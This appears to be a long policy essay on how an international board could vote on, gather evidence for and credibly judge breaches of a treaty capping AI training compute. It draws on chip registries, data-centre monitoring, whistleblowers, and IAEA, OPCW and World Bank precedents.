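| United States | No | China votes yes | 90.3% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
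| United States | No | China votes no | 31.5% | 27.9% | 24.2% |
| China | Yes, against | The United States votes yes | 82.6% | 81.7% | 80.8% |
| China | No | The United States votes yes | 97.1% | 96.1% | 95.0% |

Without recusal, the United States could block any finding against itself, even if all 34 other governments voted in favor. It could also find against China on its own, since its 75% of the votes would meet a simple majority or the IMF's 70% requirement. If a finding required 85%, China could avoid one if even one other member failed to vote yes, so China would probably press for that threshold.

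Recusal barely mattered with equal votes, but it has a large effect when votes are weighted by computing power. If the United States is accused and steps aside, China holds 60% of the remaining votes and can decide the case alone. If China is accused, the United States holds 88%. In either case the accused state's main rival controls the verdict, and the other 33 governments can affect it only if that rival abstains.

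The Banzhaf index measures how much influence a member's votes give it. It counts, across every possible combination of members voting yes, how often that member could turn a win into a defeat by changing sides. Petróczy calculated the index for all 191 IMF members. With a threshold of 50%, the United States has 16.49% of the votes but 23.26% of the voting power, because the remaining votes are spread among many smaller members.

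A member can also have a vote but no influence. In the early council of what became the European Union, Luxembourg's single vote could never change a result, because the other members' votes and the threshold were all even numbers. On the imagined board, China's 15% would likewise never change a result at any threshold up to 75%, because a proposal would pass whenever the United States supported it and fail otherwise.

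Raising the threshold weakens the largest member's ability to push decisions through, but also makes decisions harder to pass. At 58%, US voting power in the IMF falls to 16.94%, close to its share of the votes, but only 26% of the possible combinations of members can pass anything. This index of voting power measures how often a member makes a difference when all combinations are equally likely, so it is a poor guide to a veto. At 85%, the United States, Japan, China and Germany each have an index of 2.91%, although only the United States can block a decision alone.

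A cap on votes would work better than a higher threshold. Suppose no state could hold more than 20% of the votes, so that the United States and China held 20% each and the other 33 members shared 60%. If the United States were accused and voted no, and China voted yes, the three tallies would be 65.5%, 60.0% and 54.5% in favour. The finding would pass by simple majority in all three cases, even if the United States were not recused.

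If China also voted no, the finding would pass on the 26–2–7 tally and fail on the 20–4–10 tally. On 23–3–8, each side would have exactly 41.8% of the votes, and the finding would fail under the IAEA's rule for ties. So the two countries could protect each other in the closer cases.

### Should the strongest states have more votes?

The best argument for weighting votes is that it could encourage the countries that matter most to join and pay. Petróczy describes a model by Blomberg and Broz (2007) in which rich countries provide more to the IMF when their contributions buy them votes, because votes give them control over its policies. An AI inspectorate would be expensive, and the United States and China, the two countries whose membership matters most, are also the best able to pay for it. The United Nations' scale for dividing its regular budget, which the OPCW also uses with some adjustments,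 assigns 22% to the United States and about 20% to China. If the inspectorate used that scale but gave board members equal votes, the two countries would pay for about two-fifths of the inspections and cast two of the 35 votes on the results.

Weighted votes would also spare the two powers a verdict from governments with no AI industry and nothing to lose from a strict cap. The Umbrella Group made its demand over Kyoto for much the same reason. A government that would never ratify a treaty with equal votes might ratify one that gave it 20% or more of the votes.

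But in the IMF, the members with the most votes are mainly lenders, and the conditions fall on borrowers. On an AI board, the states with the most votes would be the main suspects. Blomberg and Broz's argument may explain why the United States would pay for such a board, but if it could block any finding against itself, the board would be of little use to anybody else. Other countries also have a stake, because they would have to live with the consequences of a dangerous model, whoever trained it.

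Voting weights are also slow to change. The IMF still used a quota formula from 2008 when its members met in April 2026, and any change in quotas requires an 85% majority under the *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1944). The United States can therefore veto a cut in its own share. Shares of computing power can shift within a year or two, as data centres open or export controls tighten. Tying votes automatically to computing power would keep them current, but it would also reward states for building more chips under an agreement meant to restrain AI.

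The United States and China may both reject equal votes, so negotiators could offer them guaranteed seats instead of extra votes. On the OPCW's Council, 16 of the 41 seats go, as a rule, to the states with the most significant chemical industries in their regions, but each of those states still casts only one vote. With similar seats, the United States and China could always argue their case and question the inspectors, but they could not decide the outcome themselves.

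Large contributors could also have weighted votes over the budget but not over findings. That would give them some protection against waste, while a finding could pass by two-thirds of the votes cast, with neither the accused nor the accuser voting. This combination looks the most workable. It would pass all three tallies, require more than a bare majority, and prevent abstentions from defeating a finding. It is much more doubtful that Washington or Beijing would sign it. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of the annotated treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, borrows its procedure from the chemical weapons treaty, but the draft's 15-seat council decides by majority. Requiring two-thirds of all members would raise the threshold from eight votes to ten, a concession that might make the draft slightly easier to accept.

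### Abstentions, empty chairs and bought votes

An accused state would lobby board members well before the vote. In November 2024, Iran's foreign minister called his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan, all members of the IAEA Board, to warn against a Western resolution, Iran International reported. The resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions. Burkina Faso voted no, but the call may have made no difference, because Russia, the main foreign backer of its military government, also voted no.

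A major AI power could offer other governments far more than Iran could, or threaten them with far worse. A stricter voting rule can make a finding much easier for it to block, because fewer governments have to change their votes. In the 26–2–7 vote, 26 members voted in favor, 2 voted against and 7 abstained. Suppose the accused had asked supporters of the finding only to abstain, which is easier for them than voting no. Under a simple majority of votes cast, it would have had to persuade 24 governments. If the treaty had required two-thirds of all members, it would have had to persuade only three.

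The accused state could also try to deny the Board a quorum. The IAEA Board cannot act unless 24 of its 35 governors are present. If every member that opposed the finding or abstained walked out, 26 supporters could still act, but 23 or 20 could not. A boycott could therefore bring the IAEA's simple-majority rule very close to the OPCW's requirement of two-thirds of all members. However, every abstainer would have to side openly with the accused, which abstaining is meant to avoid. An AI treaty could remove the risk by counting absent members towards the quorum if they had received proper notice.

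Research on other international bodies suggests that governments pay for influence over small states' votes. On average, a country's aid from the United States rose by 59% while it held one of the ten elected seats on the UN Security Council, and its aid from UN agencies rose by 8% (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006). Aid rose more in years with major diplomatic events, when a vote would be worth more, and the increase disappeared when the country left the Council.

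Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2015) later found the same pattern in loans. Across 314 IMF lending arrangements from 1992 to 2008, governments with a temporary Security Council seat received about 30% softer conditions. The United States and its allies have a lot of influence over IMF loans, so easing the conditions could be a quieter way to reward a friendly vote.

Neither study shows that the money changed a vote. A seat on the Council also brings a small country more attention, and its diplomats might use that attention to ask for aid. But aid rises when a country is elected, falls when it leaves and peaks in important years, which is hard to explain unless donors expect something in return.

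Punishment for a vote is easier to document. In November 1990, Yemen voted against a resolution authorising force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that it was the most expensive vote he would ever cast, and the United States cut off about $70 million in aid. The resolution had passed anyway, and the cut was presumably meant as a warning to other governments.

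On an AI board, the favours might be chip licences, cheap access to models or a new data centre. Researchers would find these harder to trace than aid, because companies would supply them and could cite commercial reasons. A member elected for two years would have to weigh one vote against technology its economy might need for a decade.

Weighted voting would discourage some vote buying, because nobody would pay much for 0.3% of the vote. A secret ballot would keep votes equal and make bribery riskier, since the buyer could not check how the bribed member voted. The IAEA Board meets in private unless it decides otherwise, but governors vote by show of hands, and diplomats told reporters the result of the June 2026 vote the same day. A secret ballot would also prevent parliaments and voters from learning how their own government voted. That might still be acceptable if it let the board find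 against a state that could punish half its members.

Reverse consensus makes lobbying governments almost pointless, because the accused could win over 34 of the 35 members and still lose if the accuser refused to reject the finding. The accused would do better to pressure the three panel members or cast doubt on the inspectors who supplied their evidence.

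## What evidence could inspectors gather against a state that builds its own AI?

Inspectors could probably establish that a large, declared data centre had trained a model. Measuring how much computing the training used would be harder, and they might never find a training run spread across small hidden sites. Most of the technical methods that could settle these questions do not yet work against a government that controls the building, the chips and the staff. A refusal to give inspectors access may be the easiest breach to prove.

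### What a board would have to establish

To find the government noncompliant in the data-centre case, a board would need proof that the chips trained a model, that the training used more than 10^27 FLOP, and that the government is responsible for what a company did.

Chips that run at full power for 120 days might be training a model, answering users' questions or forecasting the weather. Some explanations of that use are easy to doubt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, gives the example of an AI company that says it used $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations.

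The size of the run depends on what share of their peak speed the chips achieved during training, which outsiders cannot see. The estimate of 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP assumed 40%. At 32%, the total would be just under the cap, and the government could plausibly blame faults and idle time for the difference. The treaty would also have to specify which operations count, because an H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

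Whether a state is responsible for a company's training run is partly a legal question. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for arming the contras but not for abuses the contras committed, because nobody had proved that the United States had effective control of those operations. Under a similar test, an AI board would need evidence that officials directed the company's training run, and that evidence would mostly be in the government's files. The treaty could avoid this problem by making each state responsible for every training run on its territory, whoever carried it out.

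Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their territory. A host government should notice a violation sooner than foreign inspectors would, so its failure to report one is a sign of complicity. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the government's regulators may have missed the violation.

A finding of noncompliance under the IAEA's model does not require bad intent, but governments deciding how to vote would want to know whether the state meant to break the rules. Falsified logs, or chips moved to an unlisted building, would point to a deliberate breach. If the company deceived a regulator that never checked its figures, the state was negligent. A disagreement over whether training counted as one run or two could be in good faith, and more inspections would not settle it.

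An accused government has an incentive to present a deliberate breach as an honest dispute over how to count training runs. A good test is whether it raised the question before training began or only after someone noticed the runs. A treaty could make that test routine by requiring governments to submit such questions in advance.

### Declarations and chip records

Inspectors would start with what the state and its companies declared. Baker and colleagues propose that companies declare which large clusters of AI chips they own and how they use them, and inspectors would then look for false entries and omissions. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, warns that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. Declarations still help because they commit a government to one account. A government that had declared two runs beforehand,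 each with its own code and data, would have a much stronger defence than one that had declared a single run.

Inspectors could gather records of AI chips, which are harder to fabricate than some other evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says a registry of chips' owners and locations is highly feasible within a year. Inspectors would visit declared sites, check a random sample of the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They could also track new chips from the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

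Chips already sold are the main gap. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but about a million might remain unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Knowing a chip's owner also does not reveal its location. Epoch AI traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

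Records of AI chips would probably be more reliable for the United States than for China. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, so records of most American chips exist outside US control. If a Chinese factory made chips for a secret project, there might be no foreign record, and inspectors would need access to the factory.

Servers around the world could also locate a chip by sending it signals and timing its replies. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that a secure version was at least two years away. An owner who extracted a chip's private key, the secret code that identifies it, could make another chip answer in its place.

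### Inside the data centre

After locating the chips, inspectors still have to find out what they are computing. Security features built into the chips could log this work, and Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced some of the necessary technology, but Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable. The risk is greatest if the accused state's own companies designed the chips, because they could build in a way to falsify the log.

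Inspectors could instead attach their own devices. Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange, and power sensors would indicate how heavily the chips were being used. Inspectors would then repeat random parts of the declared training on a small cluster that both sides trusted. If the results matched and the declared work accounted for all the computing time, the chips would have had no time left for a secret run.

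The strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign the networking hardware beside the chips. Precise measurements could require a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. Using fewer sensors would widen the margin of error, and inspectors could then miss the excess in the data-centre case, which is only a quarter of the cap.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. Inspectors would not need to monitor each chip, but the method would not reveal a data centre that the state had never declared.

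A blunter option is to restrict the cables between chips. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast connections within the group and very slow ones to the rest of the building. Each group could run a model that answers users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to a company's code. It would also make a breach much easier to prove, because inspectors could look for forbidden connections instead of estimating FLOP.

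### Satellites and power meters

A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, so the data centre in the example would draw about 300 megawatts and be almost impossible to hide from satellites. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which a computer program identified every data centre above 10 megawatts from satellite images but missed all four smaller ones.

Inspectors cannot tell from a picture of a cooling plant or an electricity bill what the chips inside are doing. Cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads, and the United States alone has at least 137 of them. Training and other AI work may produce different patterns of power use, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could tell the two apart if a state were trying to disguise them.

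A state could also divide the work among many small sites. If it spread 100,000 chips over 100 sites, each site would draw about one megawatt and use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or a hotel. Training across distant sites is becoming more practical, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a state that works at concealment could hide even a single site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult.

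Less conventional hiding places, such as underwater data centres, have their own risks. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) calls it unclear whether anyone could build such centres at the scale frontier training requires. Baker and colleagues point out that few companies have experience building them, so a government might have to hire outside contractors, any of whom could reveal the project.

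### Staff and spies

Inspectors could use testimony from whistleblowers sooner than any other evidence. Baker and colleagues call whistleblower programmes "implementation-ready", because they need no new technology and other fields already use them. Many people also work on a large model, and any of them could be a witness. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini.

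A whistleblower programme would protect employees' anonymity, offer rewards and arrange regular in-person meetings with inspectors. But these meetings need the government's cooperation, and a government planning a breach could restrict the project to a few vetted people under surveillance. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the staff needed, so a secret project might have far fewer witnesses than GPT-4 did.

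States can gather evidence without the accused state's permission by using national technical means, which include their own satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. In an AI case, the best intelligence on one of the two major powers would probably come from the other, which could rarely reveal its sources.

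The table compares what each kind of evidence could establish. The last column mostly follows work by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart. The other columns are inferences from how the methods work.

| Evidence | Did the chips train a model? | Did training exceed the cap? | Is the state answerable? | Ready for use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Yes, if honest | Yes, if honest | Yes, if the government approved them | Yes |
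| Chip registry and inspections | No | Gives an upper limit | Shows whether chips were declared | Within about a year |
| Logs from chips | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Taps, sensors and repeated training | Yes | Approximately | No | No |
| Satellite and power data | No | Gives a rough upper limit | No | For sites above about 10 megawatts |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
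| National intelligence | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |

The methods that would measure training most precisely would tell inspectors almost nothing about who ordered it. Inspectors could learn that from staff and intercepted messages, but these sources are less likely to provide a reliable FLOP count. A board would probably need both kinds of evidence, but at present it could count on getting only one of them.

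Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research. More work was still needed in July 2026, when leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support the development of such tools, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a joint paper by researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, divided the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. It found that the methods "vary in maturity" and that arrangements acceptable to both countries would take more research and testing to find.

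### How the United States limits chemical inspections

Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre and count its chips depend less on secure hardware. This approach depends on how much access a great power would allow, which the United States has already decided for chemical weapons inspections.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets an inspected state protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment, but gives it no general right to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* nevertheless lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. Otherwise, the act makes it unlawful for any person to willfully refuse or impede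 an authorised inspection. It also forbids inspectors to send samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad.

No president appears to have used the power to refuse, and international inspectors have visited American chemical sites for decades. The law is therefore better evidence of the terms the United States sets for inspection than of obstruction. Congress would probably insist on similar terms for AI, since some data centres are used for military and intelligence work. China is unlikely to offer more, since Chatham House judges that China cannot let outsiders access model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

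A rule for AI like the one on samples would keep training logs and model weights in the country. Inspectors could still investigate. Baker and colleagues describe secure clusters in which inspectors could test a model and take away only a yes-or-no answer about compliance. This would protect the company's secrets, but governments on the board would have little evidence to examine for themselves. If the first answer was ambiguous, Baker and colleagues would let inspectors take out more information, which would increase the risk of leaks.

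The presidential exception is more serious because it could stop inspectors from entering at all. But it would also make responsibility easy to establish, because if the law forbids a company to refuse an inspection and only the President can deny one, a refusal is an act of the state. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could treat non-cooperation as a sign of a violation or as a violation in itself. The IAEA Board's 1993 finding against North Korea followed the country's refusal to allow inspections of two suspected nuclear waste sites.

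A government might refuse an inspection to protect unrelated military secrets in the building, so a refusal would not prove that it had trained an illegal model. A finding based on the refusal would be narrower than a finding that the state broke the compute cap, but it would not require an estimate of FLOP or cooperation from the staff.

### Weeks to train, years to judge

Even good evidence could arrive too late. Suppose a treaty capped training at 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the cap in the data-centre case, and a company had 100,000 H100 chips. Each can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and training achieves 40% of that. The company would reach the cap in:

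10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 2.53 million seconds ≈ 29 days

With 8-bit numbers and the same efficiency, the run would take about 15 days. If companies reported their computing once a month, such a run could start and finish between two reports. Baker and colleagues estimate that inspectors can detect violations several times faster by checking several times as often, at a roughly proportional increase in cost.

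IAEA cases take far longer. Israel destroyed a suspected Syrian reactor in September 2007, and the Board found Syria in noncompliance in June 2011. The company could have completed about 46 such runs in that time. It could have completed 15 between the Board's 2025 finding on Iran and its report to the Security Council. The North Korean case went much faster. The Board demanded access on 25 February 1993 and made its finding 35 days later, on 1 April, but the company could still have finished a run in that time. It could also have finished one in the 31 days that the International Court of Justice took to issue emergency orders in the Nicaragua case.

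In the data-centre case, the 300,000 chips would not exceed the 10^27 cap until day 97 of the 120-day run. There would be no breach to find before then, and the board would have just over three weeks left before the model was finished. After that, an order to delete the model could be very hard to enforce, because a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive that cost about $90 in 2024.

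Interim measures would therefore have to start before anyone had proved a breach. Baker and colleagues propose a series of steps for handling ambiguous evidence, beginning with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand a "precautionary pause", in which the state switches off some or all of its AI clusters while the inspectors investigate.

In the data-centre case, a treaty could require a pause if a run reached 80% of the cap, around day 77, while a dispute over counting was unresolved. The company would save the partly trained model so that it could resume training later, and inspectors would seal the logs and make sure no copy of the model left the building. The Director General would need the power to order this alone, because the IAEA Board's regular meetings are often more than a month apart and a 29-day run could fit between them.

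A government would fear that its rival might use false alarms to slow it down, so a pause should end after a fixed period unless the board extends it. At $2 an hour per chip, the rental price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, idling 300,000 chips for 30 days would cost $432 million. The other parties could agree to compensate the company if inspectors cleared it, but they could not give back the month its competitors had gained, which the government might consider the greater loss.

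It is much easier for inspectors to tell whether a 300-megawatt data centre is switched off than what it is computing. If a state were ordered to pause and its chips kept running after the deadline, the board could find it in breach of the order without first deciding whether it had trained one model or two. The order would not stop a hidden cluster, however, and a government could ignore it.

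## Would other states believe the secretariat's report?

Most states would probably believe a report based on the secretariat's own measurements, even if the United States or China rejected it, though they might still refuse to act on it. In the five cases below, powerful governments rarely persuaded others that inspectors had measured something wrongly. Secretariats lost more credibility when their information came from an interested government, when their staff disagreed in public, or when their leaders needed something from the accused.

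A government that trusts neither the accuser nor the accused can judge a report by checking whether the inspectors measured anything themselves, published their methods and stated how certain they had to be before making a finding. It can also check whether people from rival countries worked on the report, and whether the accused state could have dismissed the person who signed it or cut off the secretariat's funding.

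| Case | What the secretariat reported | Who pressed whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA on Iraq, 2003 | No sign of a revived nuclear weapons programme | The United States disputed the report and refused inspectors more time | The United States invaded, and its own search later confirmed the report |
| UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in Iraq, 1990s | Gaps in Iraq's account of its weapons | US intelligence used the inspectorate to spy on Iraq | The Security Council replaced UNSCOM |
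| OPCW on Douma, Syria, 2019 and 2023 | A chlorine attack, later attributed to the Syrian air force | Russia and Syria's supporters used leaked dissent against the OPCW | The OPCW kept its conclusion, but the dispute continues |
| World Bank on China's business rules, 2017 | China in 78th place, after staff had first calculated 85th | The Bank's leaders pressed their own staff | The Bank abolished the ranking in 2021 |
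| UN human rights office on Xinjiang, 2022 | Possible crimes against humanity | China and its supporters pressed the office not to publish | The report came out late, and the Human Rights Council declined to debate it |

### The IAEA contradicts the United States

On 7 March 2003, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no plausible sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He contradicted two parts of the US case for war, the claims that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger and that it wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, which enrich uranium.

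In *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, a speech published by the IAEA, ElBaradei explained how his staff had tested each claim. Several states had supplied documents about the alleged uranium sale. The inspectors compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with letters from the government of Niger, and outside experts agreed that the documents were "not authentic".

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. A team of centrifuge specialists examined Iraq's designs, purchase records, committee minutes and samples. They learned that Iraq had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring imported rockets, and concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The IAEA had also carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 it had not visited before, and taken its own air, water and soil samples.

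President George W. Bush doubted ElBaradei's accuracy and refused to give the inspectors more time, according to Infoplease's *Mohamed ElBaradei, 2003 News*. The United States invaded later that month, but it had withdrawn a draft Security Council resolution authorising the war because it lacked the votes. Governments had many reasons to oppose the invasion, so the IAEA's report explains only part of their opposition. In 2004 an American-led search team concluded that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme after 1991.

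The IAEA's report on Iraq was more believable to other states because it contradicted the United States, which paid about a quarter of the agency's regular budget. The IAEA had an easier task than an AI secretariat would, though, because Iraq was weak and had to let inspectors in.

### Why inspectors need intelligence from governments

A secretariat has no spies and can't search a whole country, so it needs intelligence from governments. Even after exposing the Niger documents as false, ElBaradei asked states to keep sending "actionable information". But a government can pass on false information, as happened with Niger, or use the inspectors to collect intelligence for itself, as happened with UNSCOM.

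The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it many of its experts. Because Iraq was hiding weapons, the inspectors wanted to eavesdrop on the security units moving them. TIME reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, persuaded Israel's intelligence agency to provide radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks.

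The United States also helped with eavesdropping. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the Clinton administration admitted installing listening equipment at UNSCOM's request. American officials gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept other material. Newspapers reported that the eavesdropping had helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 bombing of Iraq.

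A later Washington Post story, described in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, was worse for UNSCOM. In 1996, American technicians had installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad. According to the story, they also hid antennas in the equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM did not know about this operation, which had nothing to do with its mandate.

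None of this showed that UNSCOM was wrong about Iraq's weapons. In March 1999 a UN review panel still wanted inspections that were, "if anything, more intrusive". But 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, and Russia was already calling for UNSCOM's abolition. Arms Control Today wrote that the spying reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM that December. Iraq had stopped inspections in 1998 and did not admit inspectors again until late 2002.

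The review panel recommended using UN employees wherever possible instead of experts lent by governments. An AI secretariat would struggle to do this, because companies pay leading AI researchers several times what an international organisation could. The secretariat would be tempted to borrow experts from governments and companies, and an accused state could then call them spies.

MIRI's draft treaty would make the accusation that inspectors serve a rival government partly true, because an inspector in a Chinese data centre would also be gathering information for Washington. China would know this in advance and get the same information about American sites, which is fairer than what happened in Iraq. Other governments would still have reason to ask who the inspectors were working for.

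The North Korean case shows a better way to use intelligence. In 1992 the IAEA's own laboratory samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The United States then supplied satellite photographs of the two suspected waste sites. The photographs showed inspectors where to look, but the Board could believe the declaration was false without trusting the United States, because the IAEA had its own samples.

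The IAEA's 2011 account of suspected Iranian weapons research was easier to challenge because it relied partly on documents from member states. More than ten states had provided information, and the IAEA checked it against interviews and its own work. Iran could still dismiss the documents as forgeries, and the Niger affair had made that claim easier to believe.

The United States might tip off the secretariat about a suspected data centre in China, or China might report one in the United States. The secretariat should then count the chips and examine the logs itself, and a treaty could forbid any finding of noncompliance based only on information from another government. This rule would let some hidden projects escape, but if the host refused to let inspectors in, the board could still act on the refusal.

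### Leaked dissent over Douma

An attack in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018 killed 43 people whom investigators later named. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Two months later, a British-based group sceptical of the attack posted on its website an assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer. Henderson argued that the two gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would support the Syrian and Russian claim that rebels had staged the scene.

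In January 2020, Henderson told an informal Security Council meeting organised by Russia that there were "serious misgivings" within the team about whether a chemical attack had occurred (United Nations, 2020). Brendan Whelan, another former inspector, who had drafted much of the mission's first report, accused the OPCW of suppressing evidence.

The OPCW investigated both men. Its *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020), which calls them Inspectors A and B, found that Henderson was not a member of the mission and had stopped supporting it seven months before the final report. He had not seen all the interviews, laboratory results and expert studies. Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report and left before the mission did most of its analysis.

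The investigation gave the OPCW a good answer but also created a new grievance. An international labour tribunal later awarded Whelan €20,000 because the OPCW had censured him without following fair procedures. The tribunal did not rule on what happened in Douma, but defenders of Syria's former government presented the award as vindication, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026).

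A second OPCW team, set up to identify the attackers, had meanwhile published a much fuller report. OPCW (2023) concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The team used 66 witness statements, data on 70 samples and the help of ten outside specialists. To test the theory that the attack had been staged, it simulated almost 80,000 trajectories and commissioned two institutions to drop cylinders in trials. Its staff came from all five of the OPCW's regional groups.

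Syria had refused access to the site and said in 2021 that the cylinders no longer existed. When the team asked Russia for evidence, Russia replied that the decision creating the team went beyond the treaty. The report is far more persuasive than Henderson's assessment because the team considered his main hypothesis and used evidence he lacked. But the report came almost four years after the leak.

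The OPCW could have published Henderson's assessment in March 2019 with its reasons for rejecting it, and a leak would then have revealed very little. Al-Bab argues that the OPCW expected people to trust its experts without explanation, and that this left room for activists to imagine a cover-up. The OPCW had good reasons to hide the names of witnesses, some of whom faced threats, but it could have protected them without keeping an engineering disagreement secret.

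In 2018, when Russia was itself accused of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, it used another gap in public knowledge. Its foreign minister quoted a confidential laboratory report that mentioned BZ, a chemical once used by Western armies. A few days later, the OPCW explained that the BZ was in a control sample it had included to check the laboratory's work. If the OPCW had described its use of control samples beforehand, the quotation would have been much less effective.

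Most governments evidently continued to believe the OPCW. In 2021, after the leaks, its members voted by a wide margin to suspend some of Syria's rights, though that decision concerned other attacks. After the Syrian government fell in 2024, its successor let inspectors in. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that they found undeclared chemical weapons, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack. That discovery supports the OPCW's long refusal to accept Syria's declaration as complete, but it does not settle how the cylinders reached Douma.

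### How certain would an AI secretariat have to be?

The OPCW's standard of "reasonable grounds" is common among international fact-finding bodies and lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. The team also had no authority to find a state in noncompliance, which remained a decision for governments.

An AI treaty would need to state its standard, because the choice could decide a case. Suppose inspectors in the data-centre case know the number of chips and the length of the run but can only say that the chips achieved between 30% and 45% of their peak speed. The total could then be anywhere from 0.93 × 10^27 to 1.40 × 10^27 FLOP. The run exceeded the cap if efficiency was above about 32.2%. If every value in the range is equally likely, the probability of a breach is:

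(45 − 32.2) ÷ (45 − 30) ≈ 85%

That would satisfy a rule requiring a breach to be more likely than not, and probably a "reasonable grounds" rule too, but not one requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the secretariat published only its central estimate, the accused state could attack it for hiding the uncertainty. If it published the range without specifying a standard of proof, each government could choose the standard that suited its vote.

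### Pressure on the people in charge

If an honest estimate has a wide range, a nervous Director General can choose the convenient end. Something similar happened at the World Bank with its yearly "Doing Business" report, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company.

In 2017 senior Chinese officials complained that their country's rank of 78th in the World Bank's *Doing Business* report did not reflect its reforms. The Bank's leaders were then trying to persuade its member governments, including China, to provide more capital. The draft of the next report ranked China 85th. The Bank later hired outside lawyers to investigate. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes what happened after that draft.

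Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff to calculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have raised its rank to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled that out for political reasons and asked for another solution. A senior research director recommended publishing the real numbers. Instead, team leaders looked for data points open to some "reasonable question" and changed three of them, which put China back at 78th. In one of the changes, they gave China more credit for a law on secured loans because experts disagreed about its effect.

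Machen and colleagues explicitly did not accuse Chinese officials of impropriety. Georgieva, who had led the IMF since 2019, said in a statement it published that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (IMF, 2021). Kurtenbach (2021) reported that the IMF's board reviewed the matter and decided that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly. According to the World Bank, its staff reported the irregularities internally only in June 2020. The bank first paused the report and then abolished it.

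The changes were hard to detect because each one was defensible by itself. In the data-centre case, a secretariat could bring the run under the cap by choosing a lower estimate of chip efficiency, without falsifying anything. It could prevent this by settling on a method for estimating efficiency before any case arose and keeping a dated record of every later change. The people who negotiate funding with the United States and China should also have no say over the estimate.

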